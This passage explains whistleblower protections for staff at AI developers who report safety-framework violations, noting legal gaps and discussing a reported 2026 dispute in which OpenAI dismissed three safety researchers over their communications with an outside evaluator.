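Employees can also report that the company has violated the law, and this second ground may be easier to use. Large developers must by law follow their own safety frameworks. If a framework requires escalation when a model reaches a certain score, and managers ignore that score, a tester can report the violation without having to show that the model is dangerous. A precise published threshold therefore protects staff as well as the public. Staff have a much weaker basis for a report if the framework only promises to "consider" a response.

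If a company punishes an employee for a protected report, the employee can bring a case relatively easily. The employee has to show that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way anyway.

Large gaps remain. The section doesn't protect someone who goes to a journalist or an outside evaluator. Staff outside the covered roles have to rely on general whistleblower law, and New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower section. In the EU code, not retaliating against people who inform the authorities is one example of a healthy risk culture, although EU whistleblower law applies separately. An anonymous channel also offers little anonymity if only five people have seen the result.

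OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 shows how hard such disputes are to judge from outside. Chan (2026) reports both accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no details.

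The researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, accused OpenAI of putting its corporate interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the reason was how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored. According to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material.

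Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher can have permission to talk to an evaluator and still share something that company policy forbids, and a company can enforce a genuine policy more strictly against people who cause it trouble. No public evidence shows which happened here, and neither side has said the dispute was about an unconfirmed capability finding.

The case still matters for such findings because the researchers fear that the way OpenAI communicated about the dismissals has discouraged open disagreement about safety. Testers who share that fear may keep a doubtful result to themselves until they are sure of it. A company could reduce this risk by stating in writing, before any test begins, which results staff may share with a named evaluator and who can approve sharing other results within a day.
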